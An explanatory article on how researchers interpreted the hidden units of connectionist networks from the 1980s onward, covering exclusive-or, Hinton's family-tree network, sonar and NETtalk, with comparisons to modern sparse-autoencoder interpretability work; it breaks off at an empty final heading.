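# Interpreting connectionist networks before the deep learning era

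## Connectionist networks and the question of what they learned

Connectionism is a research programme in psychology and artificial intelligence that models thinking with networks of simple, neuron-like units joined by adjustable connections. It was strongest from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, is its best-known statement and gave it a second name, usually shortened to PDP. Rumelhart and McClelland had lost faith in the standard view that the mind works like a computer, processing symbols one step at a time. Neurons work in milliseconds and computer components in nanoseconds, yet people recognise a word or understand a sentence in about a second. That leaves time for perhaps a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain must do many things at once.

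A conventional program stores knowledge as statements that a programmer can print out and read, but a PDP network stores it in the strengths of its connections. There, as Rumelhart and his co-authors put it, the knowledge is "not directly accessible to interpretation by some separate processor". Between 1986 and the early 2000s, many researchers tried to work out from the numbers what a trained network had learned.

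### Units, weights and layers

A unit is a crude stand-in for a neuron. It has an activity level, a single number, and it receives the activity levels of other units along connections. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, describes the unit's work as two stages. The unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. Most networks also add a constant belonging to the unit, its bias. For a unit j that receives input from units i, the total is

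xⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ yᵢwᵢⱼ

The unit then turns this total into its own activity, most often with the logistic function:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The function's graph is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a total of 5 gives 0.993, and a total of −5 gives 0.007. A unit with large weights therefore behaves almost like an on-off switch, while one with small weights responds gradually.

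The most common arrangement has three layers. The input units hold whatever the designer feeds in, the output units give the answer, and the hidden units between them have no direct contact with anything outside the network. A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' activity levels. The vector for a layer of three units is a list of three numbers, which is also a point in three-dimensional space, and the vector for a layer of eighty units is a point in eighty-dimensional space.

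### Exclusive-or

The standard small example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used it in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* to show the limits of networks without hidden units. Suppose the output unit comes on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output must stay off, so θ cannot be negative. Each input alone must switch the output on, so each weight is larger than θ. The sum of the two weights is then also larger than θ, so the output comes on when both inputs are 1, where it should stay off, and no choice of weights can compute exclusive-or.

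Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. In one solution, both have a weight of 10 from each input, and the first has a bias of −5 and the second a bias of −15. The first connects to the output with a weight of 10 and the second with a weight of −10, and the output has a bias of −5. Each cell below shows a unit's total and then its activity.

| Inputs | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
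|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −5 → 0.007 | −15 → 0.000 | −4.9 → 0.007 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 5 → 0.993 | −5 → 0.007 | 4.9 → 0.992 |
| 1, 1 | 15 → 1.000 | 5 → 0.993 | −4.9 → 0.007 |

The first hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on (OR), the second only when both are (AND), and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. The weights are hand-picked, but they follow a design that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) found in networks they had trained on the more general task of telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even (*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a chapter of the PDP book).

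Until backpropagation, the field lacked a practical way for a computer to find such weights by itself. Hinton credits Paul Werbos with inventing the method around 1974, and Rumelhart and David Parker with rediscovering it independently in the early 1980s. It became widely known through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a four-page letter to *Nature*.

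The procedure starts from small random weights. (If all the weights started equal, the hidden units would receive identical corrections and could never come to differ.) The computer sets the input units, calculates activities layer by layer up to the output, and compares each output y with the desired value d. The error is half the sum of the squared differences. A little calculus then gives the rate at which the error changes with an output unit's total:

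∂E/∂x = (y − d) · y(1 − y)

For each output unit, the computer calculates how fast the error changes with the unit's total input. Multiplying this rate by the activity of a sending unit gives the rate at which the error changes with the weight on that connection. Hidden units have no desired value to compare with, so the computer works backwards from the output units. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the rate for every output unit the hidden unit feeds by the weight on the connection, and adds the results. The sum measures how much the error depends on the hidden unit's activity, and the computer uses it to calculate corrections to the weights coming into that unit in the same way. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats.

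*Explorations in Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, 2014), a handbook of exercises, lets students watch this happen on exclusive-or in the chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*. With its random starting weights, the network gives an output of 0.61 for the pair 1, 1, where the right answer is 0. The formula gives an error signal of about 0.15 at the output unit. The two hidden units have activities of 0.64 and 0.40, so this example lowers both of their outgoing weights, the first by more than the second. The total error hardly falls during the first thirty sweeps through the four patterns. By sweep 210, one hidden unit behaves like OR. Over the next sixty or so sweeps, the other becomes an AND unit and the error drops steeply. The network meets the training criterion before sweep 300.

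Students who train a network from different random weights get different hidden units. One student's unit may come on for "the first input but not the second" and another's for the reverse, and both solve the problem equally well. Hidden units also vary in networks that have only one, with extra connections running straight from the inputs to the output. In the version Rumelhart and colleagues trained for their chapter, the hidden unit comes on when neither input is on, and it shuts the output off. *The Backprop Algorithm* (Tveter, 1995) describes a network with the same layout and weights of 7.1 from each input to the hidden unit, 10.9 from there to the output and −4.95 along each direct connection. That hidden unit comes on when either input is on, and it pushes the output up. The two networks compute the same function with hidden units that work in opposite ways, so an observer can learn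 very little about what a hidden unit stands for from correct answers alone.

### What lies between

A designer chooses what the input units mean and what the outputs ought to be, but not what the hidden units mean. In their *Nature* letter, Rumelhart and colleagues describe hidden units as units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task", and they say that training them "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". In earlier networks, people specified all the representations. A network without hidden units has only the coding its designer supplies, and the "feature analysers" in the older perceptrons had input connections fixed by hand.

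Training sometimes produced solutions that surprised the researchers. One network learned to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. It needed only two hidden units, and Rumelhart and colleagues could explain exactly how they worked. The weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit are 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs at matching positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row adds up to zero, and a negative bias keeps the unit off. The three sizes are in a ratio of about 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-rows has a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row turns on one of the two units, which suppresses the output. Rumelhart and colleagues admit in the PDP chapter that this solution was more elegant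 than any they had thought of.

Some solutions were harder to interpret. In the same chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to copy eight inputs, only one of them on at a time, to eight outputs through three hidden units. The network's code included intermediate values, though one would expect a binary code because three on-off units have exactly eight settings. The first input produced the activations (0.5, 0, 0), the second (0, 1, 0), the third (1, 1, 0), and the last (0, 0, 0.5). The second hidden unit was on for inputs two to five and off for the rest. Since the eight inputs were arbitrary, those four had nothing in common for the unit to represent.

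The example contains both of the main kinds of representation that connectionists distinguished. In a local representation, one unit stands for one concept, as each of the eight input units stands for one item. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. The three hidden units form a distributed representation, since identifying an item requires the activities of all three. Most connectionists expected useful hidden layers to be distributed, and they argued for years about whether that was a strength or a weakness.

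### Who looked inside, and what they wanted

Cognitive scientists wanted a theory of the mind, and Rumelhart and McClelland addressed their book mainly to psychologists, as an alternative to the models then dominant. A network might make the same mistakes as a child or a tired reader, but this success is puzzling until someone can explain how the network does it. If its hidden units represented something like grammatical categories or family relationships, the network could show how such categories might arise from experience without anyone writing them in. It might still be a good imitation if the units represented nothing recognisable, but it would be hard to call it an explanation.

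Neuroscientists had a more practical use for simulated networks, as a source of hypotheses about what real neurons compute. An experimenter with an electrode records from a few cells at a time and seldom knows how they connect to others, whereas every activity and weight in a simulated network can be inspected. David Zipser and Richard Andersen used backpropagation to train a network to respond to visual stimuli. According to Hinton, its hidden units came to respond much like real neurons in a part of the cortex that converts signals from the retina into a form that deeper visual areas can use. This match suggests what the cells may be computing, but it is weak evidence about how they came to compute it, because few people believed that brains learn by backpropagation. Rumelhart and colleagues called this implausible in the letter that made the method famous, and Hinton thought the most serious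 objection was that it needs a teacher to supply the right answer for every example.

Engineers had their own reasons to look inside networks. By 1992 Hinton could list networks that read handwritten digits, predicted currency exchange rates, raised the yields of chemical processes and picked out precancerous cells in Pap smears. People who rely on such a system have reason to ask why it flags a particular cell, and some engineers hoped to turn trained networks into if-then rules that a specialist could check. They also wanted smaller networks, because training time grows much faster than network size. Looking inside a network could help them shrink it. Rumelhart and colleagues would often give a network more hidden units than it needed, notice that some went unused, and work out from the rest a solution with fewer.

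All three groups worked with networks that now look tiny. Most had between ten and a few hundred hidden units. Hinton's digit reader had 256 inputs, nine hidden units and ten outputs, and he could print all of its weights, about 2,400, in nine small panels. A network in the PDP book by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had 24 hidden units. They trained it by a slower method, the Boltzmann machine, to tell whether one row of eight units was a copy of another row shifted left, shifted right or not shifted. They drew each hidden unit's weights as black and white rectangles and went through the drawings one at a time. One unit responded best when the fourth position in the first row and the fifth in the second were on together, and it supported the answer "shifted right". Most of the others were similar detectors for other positions. Five seemed to do very little, and the network recognised at best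 89% of the shifts. Researchers could inspect these networks by eye because they had so few units, but needed other methods as soon as the layers grew.

Mechanistic interpretability, a programme that took its name around 2020, has similar aims for much larger networks, above all language models. It tries to reverse-engineer them into features and algorithms that people can understand. In this field, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space, where each activation vector is a point. A circuit is a group of features or units, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In activation patching,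 researchers run a network on two different inputs, copy the activity of a chosen part from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

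## Hinton's family-tree network: reading units and weights one at a time

Connectionists expected distributed representations to help a network generalise. If two concepts have similar activation vectors, a weight change that stores a new fact about one also affects the network's answers about the other. In the early demonstrations, however, the experimenter had chosen the vectors so that similar concepts got similar ones. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, set out to show that a network could learn suitable vectors by itself from only a list of facts.

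The facts concern two families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve members in three generations. The two family trees have the same shape, so everyone has a counterpart. Colin, in the youngest English generation, corresponds to Alfonso. A fact consists of a person, a relationship and another person, as in "Colin has-father James". Hinton used twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. These give 104 questions of the form "who is Colin's father?" that can be answered from the trees. Eight of them have two answers, because Colin, his sister Charlotte and their Italian counterparts each have two uncles and two aunts.

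The network receives the first person and the relationship, and has to turn on the output unit for the second person, or for both people if there are two right answers. It has five layers:

| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the first person, 12 for the relationship |
| Second | 6 for the first person, 6 for the relationship |
| Central | 12 |
| Fourth | 6 |
| Output | 24 for the second person |

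Each group of input units connects only to its own six units in the second layer. From the second layer on, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The network has 576 weights in all.

The input code contains no information about the family. It is a local representation, with one unit per person, so a question about Colin turns on his unit and leaves the other 23 off. Colin's input is therefore as different from his sister's as from an Italian grandmother's. Hinton chose this code to remove any clue to which features would be useful. He compared it with words, whose sounds are usually a poor guide to which other words have similar meanings. Any similarity between people has to come from the weights into the second layer, which represents each person with six numbers.

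Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions for 1,500 sweeps, adjusting the weights after each sweep. It then answered all 100 correctly, with output units above 0.8 for every right answer and below 0.2 for every wrong one. This did not surprise him, since a network with enough weights can often memorise a hundred examples, and he wanted to know how the network represented the people.

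### The weight diagram

Hinton drew the weights from the 24 person inputs to each of the six person units. As in his and Sejnowski's drawings of the shift network, each weight is a rectangle, white for positive and black for negative, and its area shows the weight's magnitude. Researchers later named this kind of drawing a Hinton diagram. Each unit's panel has the twelve English people in the top row and their Italian counterparts directly below them. A unit that distinguishes the two nationalities has a row of one colour above a row of the other, while a unit that ignores nationality has two matching rows.

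Hinton described these weights as the unit's "receptive field" in the space of people. The term comes from physiology, where a visual cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field that affects it, together with the pattern of light it responds to. The weights in this network are unusually informative because only one person input is on at a time, so a unit's total input is that person's weight plus the unit's bias. Together with the bias, the 24 weights therefore determine the unit's response to every person in the network.

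Three of the six person units have a recognisable meaning. Unit 1 mostly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, with the oldest and youngest at opposite extremes of activity and the middle generation in between. Unit 6 encodes a person's branch of the family. None of these features appears in the inputs or outputs, which have no unit for "old" or "Italian", and nothing in the training examples indicates that generation is a useful property with three values.

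These features help the network answer the questions. Victoria and James are both English and both in the middle generation, but her father is Christopher and his is Andrew, so the network has to encode which side of the family each comes from. Most units ignore nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart have nearly the same six numbers. The network can therefore apply what it learns about one family to the other.

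Hinton was at first surprised that no person unit codes sex. He attributed this to the choice of relationships, since each of the twelve terms already determines the sex of the answer. A father is always male, for example, so knowing the sex of the first person adds nothing. When he drew the weights from the twelve relationship inputs, he found that one of the six relationship units served only to predict the sex of the answer. He argued that including a term like "spouse" would have put the network under more pressure to code the sex of the first person, because a spouse's sex depends on it. The hidden units reflect the questions in the training set, so an analyst who treats them as a general description of the people will miss features that were not needed to answer those questions.

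Hinton also suggested a way to avoid asking whether the network really understands what "old" means. One can list the people for whom a unit is active, instead of saying that its activity means that a person is old. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two sets, and a good representation is a collection of divisions that makes the regularities of the domain easy to express. He admitted that this is an idealisation, because a unit with intermediate activities has borderline cases, and in unit 2 a whole generation is borderline.

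### Training a network to be readable

Hinton changed the training procedure to make the diagrams easier to read. After every weight change, he reduced each weight by 0.2% of its size, a practice he called weight decay. A weight that did nothing to lower the error would shrink towards zero, and a useful one would stay large because training kept pushing it back up. Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, explain why the result is informative. Leaving aside a refinement that speeds up learning, each cycle moves a weight w by −ε·∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size, and then takes away a small fraction h of it. The weight stops changing when the two balance:

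h·w = −ε·∂E/∂w

Once training settles, each weight's size is therefore proportional to how steeply the error would rise if the weight shrank a little, so an analyst can treat the weights drawn as large rectangles as important.

The extra readability required more training. Without weight decay, the network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps, and Hinton ran it for 1,500 with decay to get the weights in his diagrams. There was also a side effect. Weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this penalty is lower when two units share a job. If two units each have weights half as large as one unit would need, the penalty falls by half:

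(½w)² + (½w)² = ½w²

Hinton noticed that weight decay sometimes produced pairs of units with very similar weights, each half the normal size. Someone reading the diagram one panel at a time could underrate the feature that such a pair represents, because it appears as two weak units instead of one strong one.

### Micro-inferences and the four held-out questions

Features of people are useful only if the rest of the network can combine them. Hinton proposed that units beyond the second layer encode what he called micro-inferences, which use some features of the known items to infer some features of the missing one. His example was a unit that becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as "has-husband" does in this conventional family. The unit then supports the conclusion that the answer is old. Such a unit helps with many facts,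 so it is an example of coarse coding, in which broadly tuned units each contribute to representing many items. It also helps the network make reasonable guesses about new people, so if the network learns enough about a newcomer, Jane, to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too.

Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky's lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word* include a similar example that uses the features from the weight diagrams. If the input person belongs to generation 3 and the relationship requires an answer one generation up, the answer belongs to generation 2. For "Colin has-father", this reduces the 24 possible answers to the 12 people in the middle generations of the two trees. Colin's nationality leaves six, and the sex implied by "father" leaves Arthur, James and Charles, so another feature is needed to pick out James, the correct answer.

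Hinton used the four questions he had left out of training to test whether the network could do this for facts it had never seen. He trained and tested it twice, starting from different random weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The right answers stood out less sharply than in training, but seven out of eight is still a good score when each question has 24 possible answers.

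Simple associations between inputs and outputs cannot explain the result. In training, the first person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so a method that relied on such pairings would have been biased against the correct answer. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, as one would expect if it represented the two families in nearly the same way and distinguished them mainly by nationality.

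Four test questions are very few, though, and Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledge in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that the 1986 network had trouble generalising when many facts were left out of training. Their method represents each person as a short list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix that turns one person's list into approximately another's. After training on 84 facts, it could generally complete all 112 in the two trees. (They count 112 because they list the two answers to a question about uncles or aunts separately.) Their result suggests that the 100 examples contained more information about the families than backpropagation extracted in 1986.

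Hinton wrote that the network's generalisations in this test agreed with the structure people see in the two families. He also wrote that he knew of no general theory of how a learner ought to generalise from examples. Without one, he could only show that the procedure gave sensible results in particular cases.

### A tiny language model

Hinton has since described the family-tree network as an ancestor of today's language models. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* of June 2025, he called it a tiny language model from 1985. He argued that it unified two theories of meaning that had seemed incompatible, one holding that a word's meaning is a set of features and the other that it lies in the word's relations to other words. The network turns each symbol into features and learns, from its errors in predicting the next word, which features to use and how they should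 interact. It stores no sentences, yet it can complete sentences it has never seen. The trade magazine R&D World quotes him as saying that he introduced the model as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a technology.

The family-tree network does resemble later language models. The lecture slides move from the family trees to a network by Yoshua Bengio that predicts the next word of ordinary text. Bengio's network also learns a vector for each word and has a layer of units that predict the next word from the features of the words before it. Large language models still begin by converting each symbol into a learned vector. However, Hinton only later described the family-tree task as predicting the next word. The 1986 paper presents it as completing propositions, and the network always gets two items in fixed positions and supplies a third. Hinton also claims that large language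 models understand language in much the same way people do. That claim needs evidence about people and about large models, which a network with 36 input symbols cannot provide.

### What the diagrams leave open

Hinton identified the features by looking at diagrams laid out to make some features easy to see. He knew that the two trees matched, and he put each Italian below the corresponding English person. With the names in random order, the nationality unit would have looked like a scatter of black and white. A feature that he had not thought of, or that grouped people oddly across the family tree, would have been much harder to spot. He gave no interpretation of units 3, 4 and 5, which are half of the network's code for people. His two diagrams show only the weights into the second layer, 216 of the 576, and omit the central layer, where the network has to combine people with relationships.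 The micro-inferences are therefore a plausible account of how the network works rather than something Hinton read off its weights.

Hinton also did not intervene on the units to test his labels. If unit 2 represents generation, changing its activity from the value for a grandchild to the value for a parent should move the network's answers up a generation. If it did not, the pattern of the unit's weights would be a poor guide to its role in the computation. The generalisation tests show that the network uses some features shared by many people, but not which unit carries which feature.

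A third uncertainty comes from the random starting weights. Exclusive-or networks with different starting weights had already solved the same problem with different hidden units, and Hinton trained two family-tree networks for his test but discussed the units of only one. Paccanaro and Hinton's results, obtained with a different method, indirectly suggest that nationality is a feature of the problem and not an accident of one network's training. When they trained their system to describe each person with three numbers, the English and Italians fell on opposite sides of a plane, and the third number came close to coding nationality by itself. This does not show that a second copy of the 1986 network would also devote a single unit to nationality.

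David Rumelhart later built on Hinton's design in a network that learned facts about plants and animals, and researchers studied its hidden layer in much more detail.

### Receptive and projective fields

Reading a unit's incoming weights is much less reliable in networks that process images than in the family-tree network. Many inputs are on at once, and the unit responds to their weighted sum, so its weights can't be read as a list of its responses. Even an accurate description of the images that excite a unit may not explain what the unit is for.

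Neuroscientists had already faced this problem with real cells. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at particular angles than to spots of light. Most researchers thought these cells detected the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) point out in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The same cells also respond less strongly to texture and gradual changes of light, and these weaker responses might carry useful information too.

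Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network on a task unrelated to boundaries. Its input was an image of a smoothly curved, shaded surface, converted into the kind of signal the visual cortex is known to receive. It had to output the surface's principal curvatures, which are the largest and smallest amounts the surface bends at a point and always occur in perpendicular directions. A cylinder, for example, bends around its circumference but not along its length. The task is difficult because the shading also depends on the direction of the light and the viewing angle.

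Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, found that the trained units had receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of cells that physiologists commonly regarded as edge or bar detectors. An experimenter who recorded from one of these units would probably have called it an edge or bar detector and been wrong, since the network had learned to extract curvature from smooth shading. The result shows that a cell's receptive field alone cannot show what it computes, and that one also has to look at its connections to later stages, which Lehky and Sejnowski named its "projective field". They did not claim to have shown that the cortical cells compute curvature.

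Plaut and Hinton had met a similar problem in a network that classified noisy tones as either rising at the start or staying level, with 97.8% accuracy. It had 54 inputs, for the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments, 24 hidden units and two outputs. In their diagram of the hidden units' weights, they put the units that supported the answer "rising" at the top, so that the diagram reflected outgoing as well as incoming weights. Each hidden unit covered several combinations of pitch and starting time, and several units covered each combination. They called this an "ecology", in which each unit fills a niche left by the others. The best incoming weights for a unit depend on its outgoing weights and on all the other units, so a unit that looks redundant or badly tuned may make sense when the rest of the layer is considered.

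### Sonar echoes

Paul Gorman and Sejnowski tried to interpret hidden units in a task where nobody knew in advance which features the network should find. Their 1988 network classified sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or from a rock of similar shape. They had 208 echoes, each reduced to 60 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands, and used half for training and half for testing. The best networks classified about 90% of the test echoes correctly. Gorman and Sejnowski then identified signal features that particular hidden units responded to, and traced these responses to patterns in the units' incoming weights.

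A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar stored echo, got 82.7% right on the same data as the network. It has no hidden units, so the network's learned features improved accuracy by at most about eight percentage points over comparing echoes. Three trained people who each classified 100 of the echoes scored between 88% and 97%, although they may have used information in the original sound that the 60 numbers left out.

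The network also did somewhat better when the training and test sets contained a balanced mix of the angles at which the sonar had struck the object. This suggests that some of what the hidden units had learned was specific to how the cylinder and the rock sound from particular angles, and might not transfer to angles missing from training. A label such as "detects metal" would be too broad for a unit like that, even if it fitted every echo in the test set.

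## NETtalk: clustering the activity of a whole hidden layer

English spelling is only partly regular. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but short in "have". Commercial speech synthesisers of the 1980s, such as DECtalk, looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied pronunciation rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network, NETtalk, to pronounce both regular and irregular words from examples alone. Most individual hidden units had no clear meaning, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied the activity of the whole layer with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest activity vectors into groups to form a tree.

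### The network and its accuracy

NETtalk moves through text one letter at a time, using a seven-letter window to give the pronunciation of the middle letter. When the "c" of "a cat" is in the middle, the right answer is /k/. The network has 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, 26 for the letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Twenty-one output units represent features of how the mouth makes a sound, such as whether the lips close or the voice is on, and the other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. To read the network's answer, Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the phoneme (a distinctive speech sound) whose code made the smallest angle with the output vector. The network has 18,629 weights, counting 18,320 connections and a threshold for each of the 309 units.

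Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained the network on 1,024 words of a first-grade child's recorded conversation. After 50 passes it got 95% of the phonemes right, and it got 78% right on the child's next 439 words without further training. They also trained networks on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary, which are among the most irregular in English. A network with no hidden units reached 82%, and one with 120 reached 98%. The larger network then scored 77% on the full dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90% after five training passes through it.

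These figures count phonemes, and a word is right only if all its phonemes are. In Rosenberg (1987), *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a similar network tested on 1,000 unseen words got 90% of the phonemes right but only 49% of the words. The 82% score also matters for the analysis, because it means direct connections from letters to sounds can do most of the task and the hidden layer adds only the rest.

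Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested how well a trained network performed after its weights were damaged. They added a different random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight, an average change of 0.25, and performance hardly fell. Larger changes lowered it gradually. A network damaged with random numbers between −1.2 and 1.2 relearned much faster than it had learned in its original training, starting from the same accuracy.

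Almost all the weights lay between −2 and 2, and steps of 0.25 were fine enough, so about 4 bits could store each weight. The whole network would need about 80,000 bits, against nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the network could not have memorised the dictionary. The comparison is weaker for the 80-unit network whose hidden layer they analysed, because they had trained it on only 1,000 words, which would take about 100,000 bits at the dictionary's average per word.

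They also concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it changed every weight a little and removed no units.

### From activities to a tree

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that had reached 95% accuracy on the 1,000 common words. For each letter of each word, they drew each of the 80 hidden units as a white square sized by its activity. On average, about 20% of the units were strongly active, and most of the others were nearly silent. One unit responded only to vowels, and a few others had equally clear roles, but most took part in several regularities.

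They suspected that the layer was organised by letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced /k/ or "c" pronounced /s/. They sorted all the activation vectors by correspondence and averaged each group, which left 79 vectors of 80 numbers. Clustering then starts with each of these vectors in its own group. The computer measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between every pair of vectors, 3,081 distances in all. It merges the closest pair, calculates the new group's distance from each of the others, and repeats until one group is left.

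Once a group has several members, the analyst needs a rule for its distance from other groups. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, where the distance between two groups is the distance between their most remote members. Single linkage uses the nearest members instead. An invented example with four vectors from a layer of two hidden units shows the difference:

A = (0.10, 0.10), B = (0.22, 0.26), C = (0.37, 0.46), D = (0.55, 0.70)

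The distance from A to B is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20. The others follow in the same way:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| B | | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| C | | | 0.30 |

A and B are closest, so they merge at 0.20. Under complete linkage, the pair AB is 0.45 from C, because A is farther from C than B is, and 0.75 from D. C and D are only 0.30 apart, so they merge next. The two pairs join at 0.75, the distance from A to D. The resulting tree has two branches, AB and CD.

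Under single linkage, AB is 0.25 from C, because B is the member nearer to C. C therefore joins AB next, and D joins last, at 0.30. This tree adds one vector at a time and shows no sign of two pairs. The four vectors lie along a straight line at slowly widening intervals, and the neat branches come from the linkage rule. Clustering returns a tree for any set of vectors, whether or not they fall into natural groups.

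The tree for NETtalk's 79 vectors separated the vowels completely from the consonants. Below that split, the vowel correspondences grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on how similar they sounded.

Rosenberg found a different arrangement in his own network, which had one output unit for each of 55 phonemes and symbols and therefore no information about how the mouth makes sounds. He averaged over 48 phonemes, measured similarity by correlation, and obtained much the same tree with two linkage rules. Vowels and consonants again separated, with two exceptions, but the consonants were now grouped by letter. The sounds that "t" helps to spell, as in "test", "thin", "this" and "nature", sat together. The most likely reason is that consonants that sound alike share output units in the original network, which makes it useful for the hidden layer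 to represent them similarly. Rosenberg's output code removed that advantage, and the influence of the letters remained. The two analyses also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that the output code caused the change.

### The untrained network

The tree describes a trained network, but some of its structure may have been there before training. Similar inputs produce similar activity even in a hidden layer with random weights, and a short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose two seven-letter windows differ in k letters. Each difference switches one input unit off and another on, so a hidden unit's total changes by the sum of 2k random weights, half of them with the sign reversed. Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew the starting weights evenly from between −0.3 and 0.3, which gives them a variance of 0.6²/12 = 0.03. The squared change in the total is therefore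 0.06k on average. Near a total of 0 the logistic function has a slope of about ¼, so the distance between the two activation vectors is roughly

√(80 × 0.06k / 16) ≈ 0.55√k

Windows that differ in one letter start about 0.55 apart, and windows with no letter in common about 1.45 apart.

All the windows averaged for one correspondence share their middle letter, so even an untrained NETtalk should group vowel correspondences by letter, with the different sounds of "a" close together. Neighbouring letters could also separate vowels from consonants, since vowels tend to have consonants on either side. Random weights are much less likely to group consonants that have different letters but similar sounds, so that part of the tree is better evidence of learning. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report a tree for the untrained network, which would have been a direct check.

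Rosenberg's analysis of the vowels brought him close to the same objection. They grouped by whether the tongue is at the front or back of the mouth, and then by its height, although the network had received no such information. But he found that English spelling already largely reflects the front-back distinction and, to some extent, height. A hidden layer that merely kept similar spellings together would therefore have shown this pattern too.

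The same question has come up again for language models. Researchers often score the features that a sparse autoencoder finds by having a language model explain each feature from examples of text, then measuring how well a model can use the explanation to tell where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar. They fell to near chance only in a control where the same word received a different random input vector each time it appeared. One explanation Heap and colleagues propose is that language itself has a sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve.

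They do not claim that trained and random models have the same features. They counted how many different words or word fragments activated each feature, and features in random models mostly responded to one or a few. In trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers. The gap in scores was also wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

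In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or let its feature directions move only slightly from random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted changes to the model's behaviour, against 0.72. Letting the directions move slightly still allows some learning, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have up to 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. In an artificial test with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that the model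 uses the features found, much as a sensible tree is weak evidence that NETtalk had learned the groups in it.

### What averages hide

Sorting by letter-to-sound correspondence before averaging rests on the assumption that the correspondence is what matters, and discards differences between individual words. Bullinaria examined those differences in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, using a modified NETtalk with a 13-letter window and 300 hidden units. The network correctly pronounced all 2,998 of its training words, including irregular ones, and 98.8% of a standard set of invented words.

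The tree of averages looked sensible, with separate branches for vowels, consonants and silent letters. John Bullinaria then clustered individual words containing "i". "Give" was grouped with regular words such as "gibe", and "pint" with "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. A reader of these clusters would have wrongly concluded that the network had not learned the exceptions. For words with "o", some of the averages were closer to each other than to the words they were meant to summarise.

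The distances between the averaged vectors gave further reason for caution. They had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.6, so most pairs were about equally far apart. Bullinaria thought clustering such data made little sense. He got the same misplaced exceptions when he cut the hidden layer to 30 units, close to the minimum for the task.

### Activity and its effect on the output

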